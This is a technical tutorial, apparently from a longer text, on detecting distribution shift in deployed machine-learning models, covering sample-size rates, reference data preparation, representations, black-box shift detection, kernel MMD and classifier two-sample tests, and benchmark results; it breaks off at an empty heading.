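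A large reference sample is especially useful when many batches share it. Bhattacharya and Valiant use their test to check whether the state of a random process with k states still depends on its starting state after a given number of steps. They compare the distribution from each starting state with the average of all k distributions. Using equal samples of about k^(2/3) on both sides of each comparison would take about k^(5/3) observations in total. Drawing about k observations from the average once, and about √k for each starting state, reduces the total to about k^(3/2), apart from logarithmic factors. A team that checks a new batch every day against one reference sample reduces its total in the same way.

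### Continuous inputs and dimension

A tester can turn continuous inputs into categories by dividing the input space into a grid. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied this approach for inputs in a d-dimensional unit cube. They assume that the densities have smoothness s, where s = 1 means that a density can't change faster than some fixed rate, and higher values mean a smoother curve. They measure the shift by the L2 distance, the square root of the integrated squared difference between the densities. The smallest shift that a test can reliably detect is then on the order of

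min(n, m)^(−2s / (4s + d))

To detect a shift of ε between smooth densities, the smaller sample therefore needs on the order of ε^−(2 + d/2s) observations. Knowing p exactly improves only the constant factor.

This is because a smooth density on a cube has a limited height, so no grid cell can be far more common than the average cell, and there is no equivalent of the 5,000 common categories. The rate comes from √k/ε². Cells need to be about ε^(1/s) wide to show the shift, so k is about ε^(−d/s), and substituting this k gives the exponent above.

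Dimension thus affects the required sample size through the number of cells. With s = 1, halving the shift multiplies that size by 5.7 in one dimension and by 128 in ten. The central region of the cube, where every coordinate lies between 1/4 and 3/4, contains half the observations from a uniform distribution in one dimension but only about one in a million in 20 dimensions. Samples of a few thousand would almost certainly have no observations there, and no test could then detect a shift confined to that region.

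Real data may lie on a surface of lower dimension inside the cube. If both distributions lie on the same surface, its dimension replaces d in the rate, even if the tester doesn't know where the surface is. A tester who doesn't know s can run the chi-squared test on a series of grids, each with cells half as wide as the last. This raises the smallest detectable shift by a factor of at most about √(log m). These results do not carry over to inputs with an unlimited range, where testing can be fundamentally different, as *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Hölder-Continuous Densities* (2021) explains.

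### When the team suspects a particular shift

Unlike in the cases so far, a tester can sometimes get samples of the expected shift in advance. A hospital that is about to replace its scanners could collect images from the new machines, and physicists can simulate collisions with and without a hypothetical particle. *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (Gerber and Polyanskiy, 2022) analyses this situation, where the tester has n observations from p, n from a specific alternative p₁, and a batch of m that comes from one of the two. "Likelihood-free" means that the tester has samples from both distributions but can't calculate the probability of an observation under either.

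Their test computes the squared L2 distance from the batch's frequencies to those of each sample, and selects the closer sample. Both distances include the same term for repeats within the batch, which varies widely when the batch is small but cancels when one distance is subtracted from the other. The test then reduces to comparing an average over the batch with a threshold, where each observation contributes its estimated frequency under p₁ minus its estimated frequency under p.

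Let N_fit be the sample size that goodness-of-fit testing would need. For smooth densities, and for categories when none is much more common than average, the test can succeed, up to constants, if and only if

m ≥ 1/ε², n ≥ N_fit and nm ≥ N_fit²

With a million such categories and a fixed ε, N_fit is 1,000, so 10,000 observations from each of p and p₁ are enough for a batch of 100. An ordinary test would need a batch of 1,000 even if p were known exactly. If some categories may be much more common than others, a batch of 100 needs about 100,000 observations from each distribution. The table gives a batch of 3,200 for the same n.

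A tester that knew both p and p₁ exactly would need a batch of at least 1/ε² observations. To make do with this minimum when p and p₁ are estimated, n must be large enough to estimate both to within about ε, which takes about k/ε² observations from each for k categories. With a larger batch, the test works even with much less accurate estimates.

In *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues (2023) also found the trade-off in experiments, using data from the search for the Higgs boson and AI-generated images hidden among ordinary photographs. In both cases, more data from the two candidate distributions allowed a smaller batch at the same error rate. They also considered batches in which only a fraction of the observations come from p₁. If that fraction is a tenth, their guarantee requires a batch 100 times as large as when all the observations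 come from p₁, provided that n is large enough.

This method only chooses between p and p₁. If the patients also change unexpectedly when the new scanners arrive, the batch may match neither sample, but the test will still pick one. A team should therefore also run a general two-sample test.

### From worst-case rates to a particular detector

These rates limit every detector. No test on 100 observations can be guaranteed to detect every large shift across a million equally common categories, even when p is known exactly. A detector that works with so few observations can do so only for particular kinds of shift.

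That may be a sensible choice. A detector that reduces each input to one score and compares averages follows the formula for a single average, which doesn't depend on k or d, but it has no useful power against shifts that leave the average score unchanged. Arias-Castro and colleagues criticise papers that report similarly favourable rates for general two-sample tests in any dimension, because those rates assume that the shift keeps a fixed shape while its size shrinks as the samples grow. They find this assumption hard to justify when both distributions are unknown, though they accept that it can make sense when the tester has prior information.

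The rates are also a poor guide to how many observations to collect. For a million categories, √k is 1,000, but the repeat-counting test above used 5,000 observations to reach ordinary error rates, even for a very large shift. An error probability of 1/3 is too high for most purposes. Running a test repeatedly on fresh data and taking the majority answer can reduce it to 1/1,000, but that takes roughly 80 runs. The closeness test by Diakonikolas and colleagues needs much less extra data. When the k^(2/3) term dominates, its sample size grows only with the cube root of log(1/δ), where δ is the error probability. Going from 1/3 to 1/1,000 multiplies that cube root by about 1.8. A test that must also tolerate small differences needs far more data, close to k observations.

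Two shifts with the same ε can need very different amounts of data. *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a pair of two-category examples. If an error code never occurs under p but has a probability of 1% under q, it will appear at least once in 95% of batches of 300 from q. If a share rises from 50% to 51%, the L1 distance is also 0.02, but detecting the change with 80% power takes a batch of about 20,000. Worst-case rates have to allow for the harder shift and for the hardest reference distribution. Canonne points out that identity testing can be much easier when p puts most of its weight on a few categories.

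A team should therefore use simulation to choose the batch size for a particular detector. It can draw batches of several sizes from spare reference data, apply the smallest shift it cares about, and count how often the detector rejects the null hypothesis at each size.

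## Preparing the reference set and the representation

A simulation of this kind is only as reliable as its reference data. Before testing, a team has to decide which data count as normal, exclude any that were used to train the model, and choose what to compute from each input. A mistake at this stage can make a test reject every batch or leave it unable to detect a serious shift at any sample size.

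### What the reference stands for

The training data are a natural reference set because they came from p, but they are often deliberately selected. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that image classifiers are commonly trained on equal numbers of each class, although real classes are rarely equally common. A test against such a set may reject on the model's first day of use, even if the model is working as intended.

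A validation set from the same source has the same problem, but the model has not been fitted to it. It suits a team that wants to know whether deployment conditions still resemble those under which they measured the model's accuracy.

Another option is to draw the reference set from a period of deployment in which the model was known to work. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, take this approach because buyers of a commercial medical model usually have no access to its training data. They use 33,560 tissue images from three hospitals to stand in for a period of normal use. Here p is the distribution during the reference period, and the null hypothesis is that it has not changed since. The test can't detect a problem that was already present in that period, so the team needs some labels from it to show that accuracy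 was acceptable.

Even an official split between training and test data can contain a shift. Rabanser and colleagues compared the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that the 6s in the training set were rotated slightly to the right. The p-value was 2.7 × 10^-10, but the difference did no noticeable harm to their classifier.

The reference and the batches also need the same sampling method. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested data from an online shop. They took the first 10,000 rows of a reference table and the first 20,000 rows of each time-ordered batch. Two columns held identifiers, one of them with about 5.9 million distinct values. In those columns the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was about 0.20 whether or not there was a shift, while the shift they had added produced only 0.06. The test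 rejected the null hypothesis for every batch. They have not established whether the identifiers or the mismatched sampling caused this, but they regard fixing either as a practical safeguard. A team can easily do both by dropping identifiers and drawing the reference from the same hours and days of the week as the batches.

### Keeping training data out of the reference

Suppose a team scores each input by its distance to the nearest training example. Every training example scores 0, because it is its own nearest neighbour, and almost every new input scores higher. If the training data also serve as the reference sample, the test will reject every batch of reasonable size, even when there is no shift.

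Most models show a milder version of the same effect. Training fits a model's parameters to particular examples, including their accidental features, so a classifier tends to be more confident on its training data than on new inputs from the same distribution.

Suppose a classifier gives a confidence above 0.99 to 90% of its 50,000 training images, but to only 80% of new images from p. With a batch of 1,000 new images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is 0.043. The gap between the two cumulative distributions is about 0.10, so the test rejects almost every time. Collecting more data makes rejection even more likely, because the threshold falls and the gap does not. A permutation test doesn't fix this, because the model was fitted to one of the samples, so the two are no longer exchangeable.

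The manual for an R package, Kamulete, in *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, warns that mixing in-sample and out-of-sample scores "voids the test validity". The remedy is to keep three sets of data apart:

1. The fitting set trains the model and anything else that needs fitting, such as an autoencoder.
2. The reference sample, which played no part in the fitting, goes through the finished model.
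3. The batch from deployment goes through the same finished model.

If the representation is fitted on separate data and q = p, its outputs for the reference sample and the batch are independent draws from one distribution, and the test keeps its intended false alarm rate. Rabanser and colleagues used 50,000 MNIST images for fitting, 10,000 as the reference and 10,000 as deployment data. A validation set used to choose between models or decide when to stop training is slightly biased as a reference, so a fresh set is safer.

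Holding data out is harder to justify when data are scarce. Models such as random forests train each tree on a random part of the data. For these models, Kamulete's package can use out-of-bag scores, which rate each observation using only the trees that did not train on it. Lipton and colleagues note that if the deployed model was trained on older data, the team does not need to split its recent data.

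Running the test on data with no shift can check the setup. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, ran their tests on 100 random splits of such data and set the significance level so that 5% of the runs would reject. This check exposes in-sample bias only if it compares the actual reference sample with fresh data from p. Comparing two halves of the training set would miss the bias, because the model has been fitted to both.

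### Reducing the dimension

Tests on whole images or records can need very large samples, so teams usually compute a shorter representation φ(x) of each input and test whether its distribution has changed. This causes no extra false alarms, because if q(x) = p(x), then φ(x) has the same distribution under both. But many inputs can share one value of φ, and the test can't detect a shift that only changes how often those inputs occur relative to one another.

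Using raw features discards no information, but testing each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image creates 784 chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by rejecting only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/784, or about 0.000064. A shift that changes many pixels slightly may not produce a p-value that small for any of them.

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the features with a few weighted sums that capture as much of the variance in the fitting set as possible. For small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, Rabanser and colleagues kept about 80% of the variance with 32 components. PCA loses anything that varied little in the fitting data. If one corner of every training image is black, its pixels have no variance, so PCA gives them no weight. A new camera that prints the date in that corner would leave every component unchanged.

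Random projections also use weighted sums, but the weights are random, so there is nothing to fit and no in-sample bias. In the usual sparse version, only about one weight in 28 is nonzero for an image of 784 pixels. With 32 sums, a given pixel has a 31% chance of appearing in none of them. If it appears in none, the projection loses any change confined to that pixel. A pixel that appears shares its sum with about 27 others, which dilute the change.

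An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. Training minimises the squared error between the input and the rebuilt version. The code therefore tends to keep large structures, which contribute most to the error, and may drop a hairline fracture even if the diagnosis depends on it.

A classifier's outputs keep what distinguishes the classes and discard much of the rest, such as the background. The predicted class keeps less information than the class probabilities. If the top probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60 on every image, the predicted classes stay the same, but a test on the probabilities will easily detect the change. With only two classes, each probability determines the other, so only one needs testing. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt point out that testing both with a Bonferroni correction needlessly halves the false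 alarm rate, which reduces the test's power.

The hidden layers of a network lie between these extremes. Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) explain in *MAGDiff* that each layer can lose information, so earlier layers may retain changes in the inputs that barely affect the final probabilities. Their method multiplies each weight in a layer by the signal entering it, then measures how far the resulting matrix is from the average matrix for each class. This gives one number per class, so the representation has the same length as the classifier's output. The method improved detection of covariate shift but did not significantly improve detection of label shift, since the output already summarises what the network has extracted about the label.

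Many teams now use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a large pretrained network computes for each input. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) took networks trained on ordinary photographs, trained them further on aerial images, and tested the features just before the classification layer. With batches of 16 to 64 images, the same test's detection rate varied with the network and the new dataset, so a result for one network may not hold for another. A network can also miss features that were unimportant in its training.

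Embeddings may also retain differences that are irrelevant to the task. Guan and Zhou compared their reference set with data from two hospitals that used other scanners. By one measure, the 512-number embeddings shifted by about 130 times the normal variation at the first hospital and 270 times at the second. Yet the model became much worse at separating tumours from normal tissue at the first hospital and slightly better at the second. The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 at the first hospital but remained better separated at the second.

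Tests on inputs and tests on predictions detect different shifts, so a team can run both and correct for running two tests. This combination was the most accurate detector Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt tested across 21 tabular datasets.

### Black-box shift detection

Lipton and colleagues proved that predicted classes are enough for a useful test of label shift, even though each one reduces a whole scan to a single word.

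Let f be a fixed classifier and ŷ = f(x) its prediction. The proof relies on three assumptions. The shift must be a label shift, so that q(x | y) = p(x | y). Every class that occurs under q must also occur under p. Finally, the confusion matrix C must be invertible, where the entry in row i and column j is p(ŷ = i | y = j), the probability that the classifier predicts class i when the true class is j.

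The prediction depends on the true class only through x, and neither f nor p(x | y) has changed. Therefore

q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y)

Averaging over the true classes gives the overall frequency of each prediction:

q(ŷ = i) = sum over j of p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j)

The same equation holds for p, with p(y = j) in place of q(y = j). Subtracting one from the other, and writing the frequencies as vectors, gives

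q(ŷ) − p(ŷ) = C [q(y) − p(y)]

An invertible matrix maps only the zero vector to zero, so the predictions have the same distribution under p and q exactly when the labels do. Since p(x | y) is fixed, equal label frequencies make the whole distributions equal. Under these assumptions, q therefore differs from p if and only if q(ŷ) differs from p(ŷ).

The team can therefore run a chi-squared test of homogeneity on the predicted classes, without labels for the batch. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose that it flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If π is the true share of patients with pneumonia, then

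share flagged = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.7π

At π = 10% the classifier flags 17% of patients, and if an outbreak raises π to 30%, it flags 31%. Each value of π gives a different share, so π can be calculated from the share flagged: (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 30%. The true and false positive rates used here, 80% and 10%, must come from held-out data. If the classifier made no errors on its training images, a team using the rates from those images would estimate π as 17% when it was actually 10%.

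A better classifier makes the test more powerful. The formula for a single share gives an effective sample size of about 56 for detecting the rise from 17% to 31% with 80% power. If the classifier instead flagged 55% of patients with pneumonia and 45% of the others, the same outbreak would raise the share flagged only from 46% to 48%, and detecting that would require an effective sample size of about 4,900. If it flagged half of each group, C would not be invertible and the share would be 50% for any π.

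The matrix is also not invertible if the classifier never predicts some rare class. In that case, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted probabilities or merging classes.

### When the shift is not a label shift

Without the label-shift assumption, the argument works in only one direction:

q(x, y) = p(x, y) ⇒ q(x) = p(x) ⇒ q(ŷ) = p(ŷ)

A change in the predictions still shows that the inputs have changed, but unchanged predictions prove nothing.

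Suppose that the outbreak comes from a new strain that leaves fainter marks on an X-ray, so the classifier flags only a third of cases instead of 80%. Pneumonia has again risen from 10% to 30% of patients. The share flagged is now

(1/3 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.17

The distribution of predicted classes is the same as before the outbreak, so a test on them rejects no more often than it would by chance, at any batch size, even though missed cases have risen from 2% of all patients to 20%.

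Rabanser and colleagues suspect that shifts which a representation hides completely are very rare unless someone designs them. With a small batch, however, a test can miss a shift whose effects only nearly cancel out in the representation. If the classifier flagged 40% of the new cases, the overall share of flagged cases would rise only to 19%, and detecting that rise would take an effective sample size of about 2,800.

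The opposite error is also possible. A new scanner might make the classifier flag 26% of healthy patients instead of 10%, with no change in how common pneumonia is. The share of all patients flagged would again be about 31%. The test would correctly reject, but the formula would wrongly indicate an outbreak.

Lipton and colleagues propose a check on the label-shift assumption. The team estimates the new class frequencies, reweights the reference examples to match them, and compares the result with the batch on some other representation of the inputs. In the original outbreak, each reference patient with pneumonia would count three times and each of the others 0.78 times. If only the class frequencies have changed, the reweighted reference should match the batch apart from sampling error. With the fainter strain, the estimated frequencies are unchanged, so the weights all equal one and the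 check becomes an ordinary two-sample test on the inputs, which may detect the fainter marks.

### Monitoring each feature or all of them together

Suppose sensors A and B on a machine each read "high" half the time, independently. Then a wiring fault makes B repeat A's readings.

| Sensor A | Sensor B | Share under p | Share under q |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 25% | 50% |
| High | Low | 25% | 0% |
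| Low | High | 25% | 0% |
| Low | Low | 25% | 50% |

Each sensor still reads "high" half the time, so a test on either one alone has no power to detect the fault, however large the batch. Testing the pairs requires very little data, because the probability that the sensors agree 20 times in a row under p is about one in a million.

The distribution of a single feature is called a marginal, and here both marginals match while the joint distribution does not. The documentation for DataEval, a library of shift detectors, gives a similar example of sensor noise that starts out independent across channels and becomes correlated. Running a separate test on each number in an embedding can miss this kind of change too. One remedy is to test combinations of features. If "high" is +1 and "low" is −1, then A + B equals zero half the time under p and never under q. Tests on random projections can detect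 some changes in correlation for the same reason.

Pullu and colleagues compared joint tests with separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each column, applying a Bonferroni correction to the separate tests. They used five families of artificial data in which the inputs kept their distribution but the rule for the labels changed, and they gave every test the labels as an extra column. The joint tests detected the change in all five families, while the separate tests missed it completely in two. The researchers acknowledge that the joint tests may have responded partly to a change in how common each label was, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the relationship between inputs and labels. A team can use this set-up only if true labels arrive in time, because the model's own predictions can't replace them.

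The researchers also added artificial label changes to the online shop's table of 137.5 million rows. When the changes affected about 5% to 10% of labels overall, their best joint test flagged 80% of the affected batches and 3% of the unaffected batches. When the changes affected fewer than 0.6% of labels, it flagged none of the affected batches.

Monitoring each feature separately is still useful because it takes little compute and a rejection points to the feature that changed, whereas a joint test gives only one p-value for all the features. A team can run both by allowing a false alarm rate of 2.5% for the joint test and dividing another 2.5% among the features. If the joint test rejects and no single feature does, the next step is to examine pairs of features, starting with those that should be independent.

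## Comparing two samples with kernel and classifier tests

The two main ways to test all the features together are kernel tests and classifier tests. A kernel test compares the similarity of inputs within each sample with their similarity across the two samples. A classifier test trains a model to tell the samples apart and checks whether it does better than guessing. Both can detect the sensor fault above, which leaves each sensor's own distribution unchanged.

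### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / γ²)

It equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, use such a kernel to define the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let x and x′ be independent draws from p, and u and u′ independent draws from q. Then

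MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(u, u′) − 2 E k(x, u)

where E is the average over the draws. If p = q, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

In the sensor example, suppose the kernel assigns a similarity of 1 to two readings that match on both sensors, 1/2 if one sensor differs and 1/4 if both do. The average similarity is 0.5625 for two readings from p, 0.625 for two from the faulty machine, and 0.5625 for one reading from each. MMD² is therefore 0.0625, while the same calculation on either sensor alone gives zero.

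Some kernels miss certain differences. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, can't distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance. A Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that MMD is zero only if p = q. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes that the method can represent distributions over arbitrary spaces, so the inputs don't have to be numbers. Gretton and colleagues applied it to graphs, for instance.

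The name comes from an equivalent definition. The MMD is the maximum difference between a function's mean under p and its mean under q, taken over all functions that are sufficiently smooth as measured by the kernel. The function that reaches this maximum, called the witness function, is proportional to an input's average similarity to p minus its average similarity to q. It is high where the reference has more of the data and low where the batch does, so it also shows where the samples differ.

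### A calculation with six points

To estimate MMD² from samples, a tester replaces each average with an average over pairs of observations:

MMD² estimate = (average k over pairs within the reference) + (average k over pairs within the batch) − 2 × (average k over pairs with one observation from each)

The estimate is unbiased because it leaves out the comparison of each observation with itself, which always scores 1.

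Suppose that the reference readings are 1, 2 and 3, and the batch readings are 4, 5 and 6. With γ = 2, the kernel depends on distance as follows:

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 0.779 | 0.368 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

The distances within the reference are 1, 1 and 2, so the average similarity is (0.779 + 0.779 + 0.368) / 3 = 0.642. It is the same within the batch. The nine pairs across the samples average 0.208. The estimate is

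0.642 + 0.642 − 2 × 0.208 = 0.868

If the reference were 1, 3 and 5 and the batch 2, 4 and 6, the estimate would be −0.433. The true MMD² is never negative, but an unbiased estimate must sometimes fall below zero to average zero when the distribution hasn't changed.

### Choosing the bandwidth

If γ is very small, two inputs count as similar only when they are almost identical. For categories, this makes MMD² the sum of (p_j − q_j)², and the estimate depends only on how often observations match, as in the repeat-counting tests. If γ is very large, MMD² is roughly 2/γ² times the squared distance between the two means, so the test barely detects changes in spread or shape.

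The default is the median heuristic, which sets γ to the median distance between pairs in the pooled data. For the six readings, this gives γ = 2. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, point out that no theory explains when this is a good choice. In their simulations, the heuristic gave the highest power for normal distributions, but larger bandwidths worked better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails.

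The median can also reflect the wrong scale. In a standard test problem called Blob, both distributions consist of nine clusters, and only the shape of the clusters differs. Only one pair of points in nine comes from the same cluster, so the median distance reflects the gaps between clusters. A kernel that wide blurs the differences in shape that the test needs to detect.

### The cost of comparing every pair

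A kernel test with 10,000 observations on each side compares about 200 million pairs. Rabanser and colleagues ran their kernel tests only up to 1,000 deployment images for this reason. Random Fourier features can reduce the computation by replacing each input with a few hundred numbers whose products approximate the kernel, so the test only has to compare two averages. Pullu and colleagues used this method to compare each batch of about 2.75 million rows with 100,000 reference rows in a median of 2.7 seconds. The exact kernel test took 36 seconds on subsamples of 3,000 rows.

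### Calibration by permutation

An MMD² estimate of 0.868 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the estimate would be if the distribution had not changed. A permutation test approximates this by repeatedly shuffling the pooled observations between the two samples and recomputing the estimate.

There are 20 ways to choose three of the six readings as the batch. Only the actual arrangement and the one with the samples swapped give an estimate as high as 0.868. The next highest value is 0.24. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, so the test can't reject at the 0.05 level even though the samples don't overlap. With four readings in each sample, there are 70 arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70 = 0.029.

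Larger samples have too many arrangements to list, so the tester shuffles at random B times. If T of the shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

(T + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 counts the actual arrangement as one of the possibilities. Without it, the p-value could be zero and the false alarm rate could exceed the chosen level. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Shuffling doesn't change the kernel values, so the tester computes them once and only changes which sample each observation belongs to.

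Some tests avoid shuffling. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes one that is hundreds of times faster than the permutation version but loses about a factor of √2 in power.

Teams need to calibrate the threshold for whichever method they use. Pullu and colleagues tried a fixed threshold on another statistic, the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages the distance between the samples along random directions. In 60 comparisons with no shift, the fixed threshold gave false alarms 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the sample size. They calibrated their random-feature kernel test by permutation, and its false alarm rate was consistent with 5% at every sample size.

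### Why the observations must be exchangeable

Shuffling is valid only if the observations are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning every arrangement of the pooled data is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but repeated measurements usually don't.

Suppose each sample has 100 scans, with ten nearly identical scans from each of ten patients. Each sample contains about as much information as ten scans. Shuffling individual scans spreads each patient across both samples, which makes the shuffled samples look much more alike than two real groups of ten patients would. For a test on an average, the shuffles understate the variance by a factor of ten. A nominal 5% test would give false alarms more than half the time, by the same formula as for a reference wrongly treated as exact.

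The remedy is to shuffle by patient, keeping each patient's scans together. With 20 patients, there are still 184,756 arrangements. Video frames and sensor readings taken seconds apart have the same problem, and a team can shuffle them in blocks long enough to be roughly independent. Shuffling individual scans or frames more times doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong null distribution.

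### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

The other approach turns the comparison into an ordinary prediction task. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe it for samples of equal size:

1. Label every reference input 0 and every batch input 1.
2. Shuffle the inputs and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label.
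4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%.

These labels record only which sample an input came from, so the test doesn't need true labels such as diagnoses. If p = q, an input carries no information about its source, so the number of correct answers on a held-out set of size h is distributed like the number of heads in h fair coin tosses. The standard deviation of the accuracy is then 1/(2√h).

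An accuracy barely above 50% can therefore be strong evidence when the held-out set is large:

| Held-out inputs | Accuracy needed to reject at 0.05 | p-value if accuracy is 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 0.00003 |

The accuracy is often low because most inputs could have come from either sample. Even a perfect classifier can reach only

1/2 + ε/4

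where ε is the L1 distance between p and q. When the share of class A rises from 20% to 23%, ε is 0.06, and the best possible accuracy is 51.5%. A classifier reaches it by assigning class A inputs to the batch and all others to the reference. Similarly, if a tenth of the batch looks like nothing in the reference and the rest is unchanged, the best possible accuracy is 55%, even if the model fails on every one of the strange inputs.

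Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the approximate power of the test. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + a, the power at the 0.05 level is

Φ((a√h − 0.82) / √(1/4 − a²))

A classifier test needs about 620 held-out inputs for 80% power if the classifier's accuracy is 55%, and about 6,900 if it is 51.5%. Using more data for training may raise the accuracy but leaves fewer inputs for the test, so the usual compromise is to split the data in half. A simple classifier needs less training data but misses differences that are more complicated.

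Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network to distinguish conference papers on different subjects, such as deep learning and neuroscience. With test sets of 138 to 394 papers, the classifier test detected the difference every time in all five comparisons. A kernel test that used every pair of papers detected it 88% to 100% of the time.

A failure to reject may mean that the samples are alike or that the classifier is poor.

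### Using scores instead of accuracy

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two disadvantages of accuracy-based tests: they can't use the full sample for the test statistic, and the statistic takes only discrete values, which reduces power. Comparing the accuracy with that of coin tosses can reduce power further.

Suppose that the held-out set has 100 inputs from each sample, and five of the batch inputs contain an error code that never occurs in the reference. The classifier assigns those five to the batch and everything else to the reference, so it gets 105 out of 200 right. If the tester compares this score with 200 fair coin tosses, the p-value is 0.26. If the tester shuffles the labels instead, the p-value is 0.03, which is the probability that all five error codes land in the batch. The coin-toss calculation overstates the random variation in the score because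 this classifier gives nearly every input the same answer.

The classifier's confidence provides further information. A predicted probability of 0.51 and one of 0.99 lead to the same answer, but the second is much stronger evidence. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, therefore use the average score of the held-out reference inputs minus that of the held-out batch inputs. They prove that the function with the lowest squared prediction error also gives the test the highest power in large samples. For samples of equal size and a reference label of 1, that function is

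h(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Because this is the probability that an input x came from the reference, any software that predicts probabilities well can supply the test statistic. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) uses a neural network's log-odds in a similar way. In both tests, the tester computes each held-out score once and then shuffles the scores, without retraining the model.

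### Learned kernels and automated tests

A tester can also train the kernel. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) pass the inputs through a neural network trained to maximise the power of the resulting MMD test. A Gaussian kernel has the same width everywhere, but a deep kernel can be narrow in one region and wide in another, which suits problems like Blob. They show that their method includes classifier tests as a special case and argue that it generally improves on them.

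Kübler and colleagues question whether the kernel is necessary. Their test learns one score per input and uses AutoML, software that tries many kinds of model and combines the best, to choose the model. By default, the test spends five minutes training on half the data, then runs a permutation test on the other half. This simpler test had more power than the deep kernel test on the Blob dataset.

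MMDAgg runs MMD tests with several kernel bandwidths and adjusts their thresholds to keep the overall false alarm rate at the chosen level. It doesn't train anything, so it can use all the data for the test, but the tester has to list the candidate kernels in advance.

### Combining tests on single features

The simplest alternative to a joint test is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature with a Bonferroni correction. With K features, each test runs at a level of 0.05/K, so the probability of at least one false alarm is at most 0.05, regardless of how the features depend on one another.

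The correction raises the gap needed for rejection slowly as the number of features grows. With 100 observations on each side, a single test rejects when the gap between the two cumulative curves reaches about 0.19. The required gap rises to 0.24 with ten features and 0.32 with 784. But the correction is severe when samples are very small. With ten observations on each side and 784 pixels, the test can reject only if some pixel separates the two samples completely.

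Bonferroni is also too strict when features are correlated. If all K tests were copies of one test, the overall false alarm rate would be 0.05/K. For binary classifiers, the correction sets the threshold at 0.025, but Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt could raise it to 0.089 on average and still keep false alarms at 5%. A tester can also shuffle whole rows between the two samples, which preserves the correlations, and compare the smallest observed p-value with the smallest one from each shuffle.

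### What "Failing Loudly" found

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on two sets of small images: the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. They simulated ten shifts:

- random noise at three strengths
- rotation, movement and zoom, also at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to fool a classifier
- removal of images of one class
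- two combinations of image changes with a changed class mix

Most shifts were tested with 10%, 50% and 100% of the images affected, and batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected at the 0.05 level, averaged over all these settings. "Domain classifier" is the paper's name for the classifier test, which was scored by its accuracy.

| Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
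|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-feature, on class probabilities | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Per-feature, on raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Chi-squared, on predicted classes | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Kernel, on an untrained autoencoder | 20 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| Kernel, on raw pixels | 14 | 28 | 55 | not run |

The per-feature tests on class probabilities, a form of black-box shift detection, performed best overall. The researchers were surprised that separate tests did about as well as joint tests despite the correction for multiple testing. The domain classifier did badly with small batches because it needed half of each sample for training. With ten images per side, it could train on only ten images in total and then had to classify at least nine of the other ten correctly to detect a shift.

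Weak noise remained very hard to detect. Even with 10,000 images, the tests on class probabilities detected the weakest noise 10% of the time and medium noise 37% of the time. With 1,000 images, kernel tests on the autoencoder detected the weakest noise 7% of the time, medium noise 30% of the time, and the removal of a class 30% of the time. The tests on class probabilities needed only 20 images to detect the shift every time when all the deployment images were zeros and some were also distorted.

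These percentages come from a particular mix of artificial shifts, so 47% is not the probability of detecting a real shift. The figures for single shifts are also imprecise, because each comes from about 30 runs and has a standard error of up to nine percentage points.

### What later studies found

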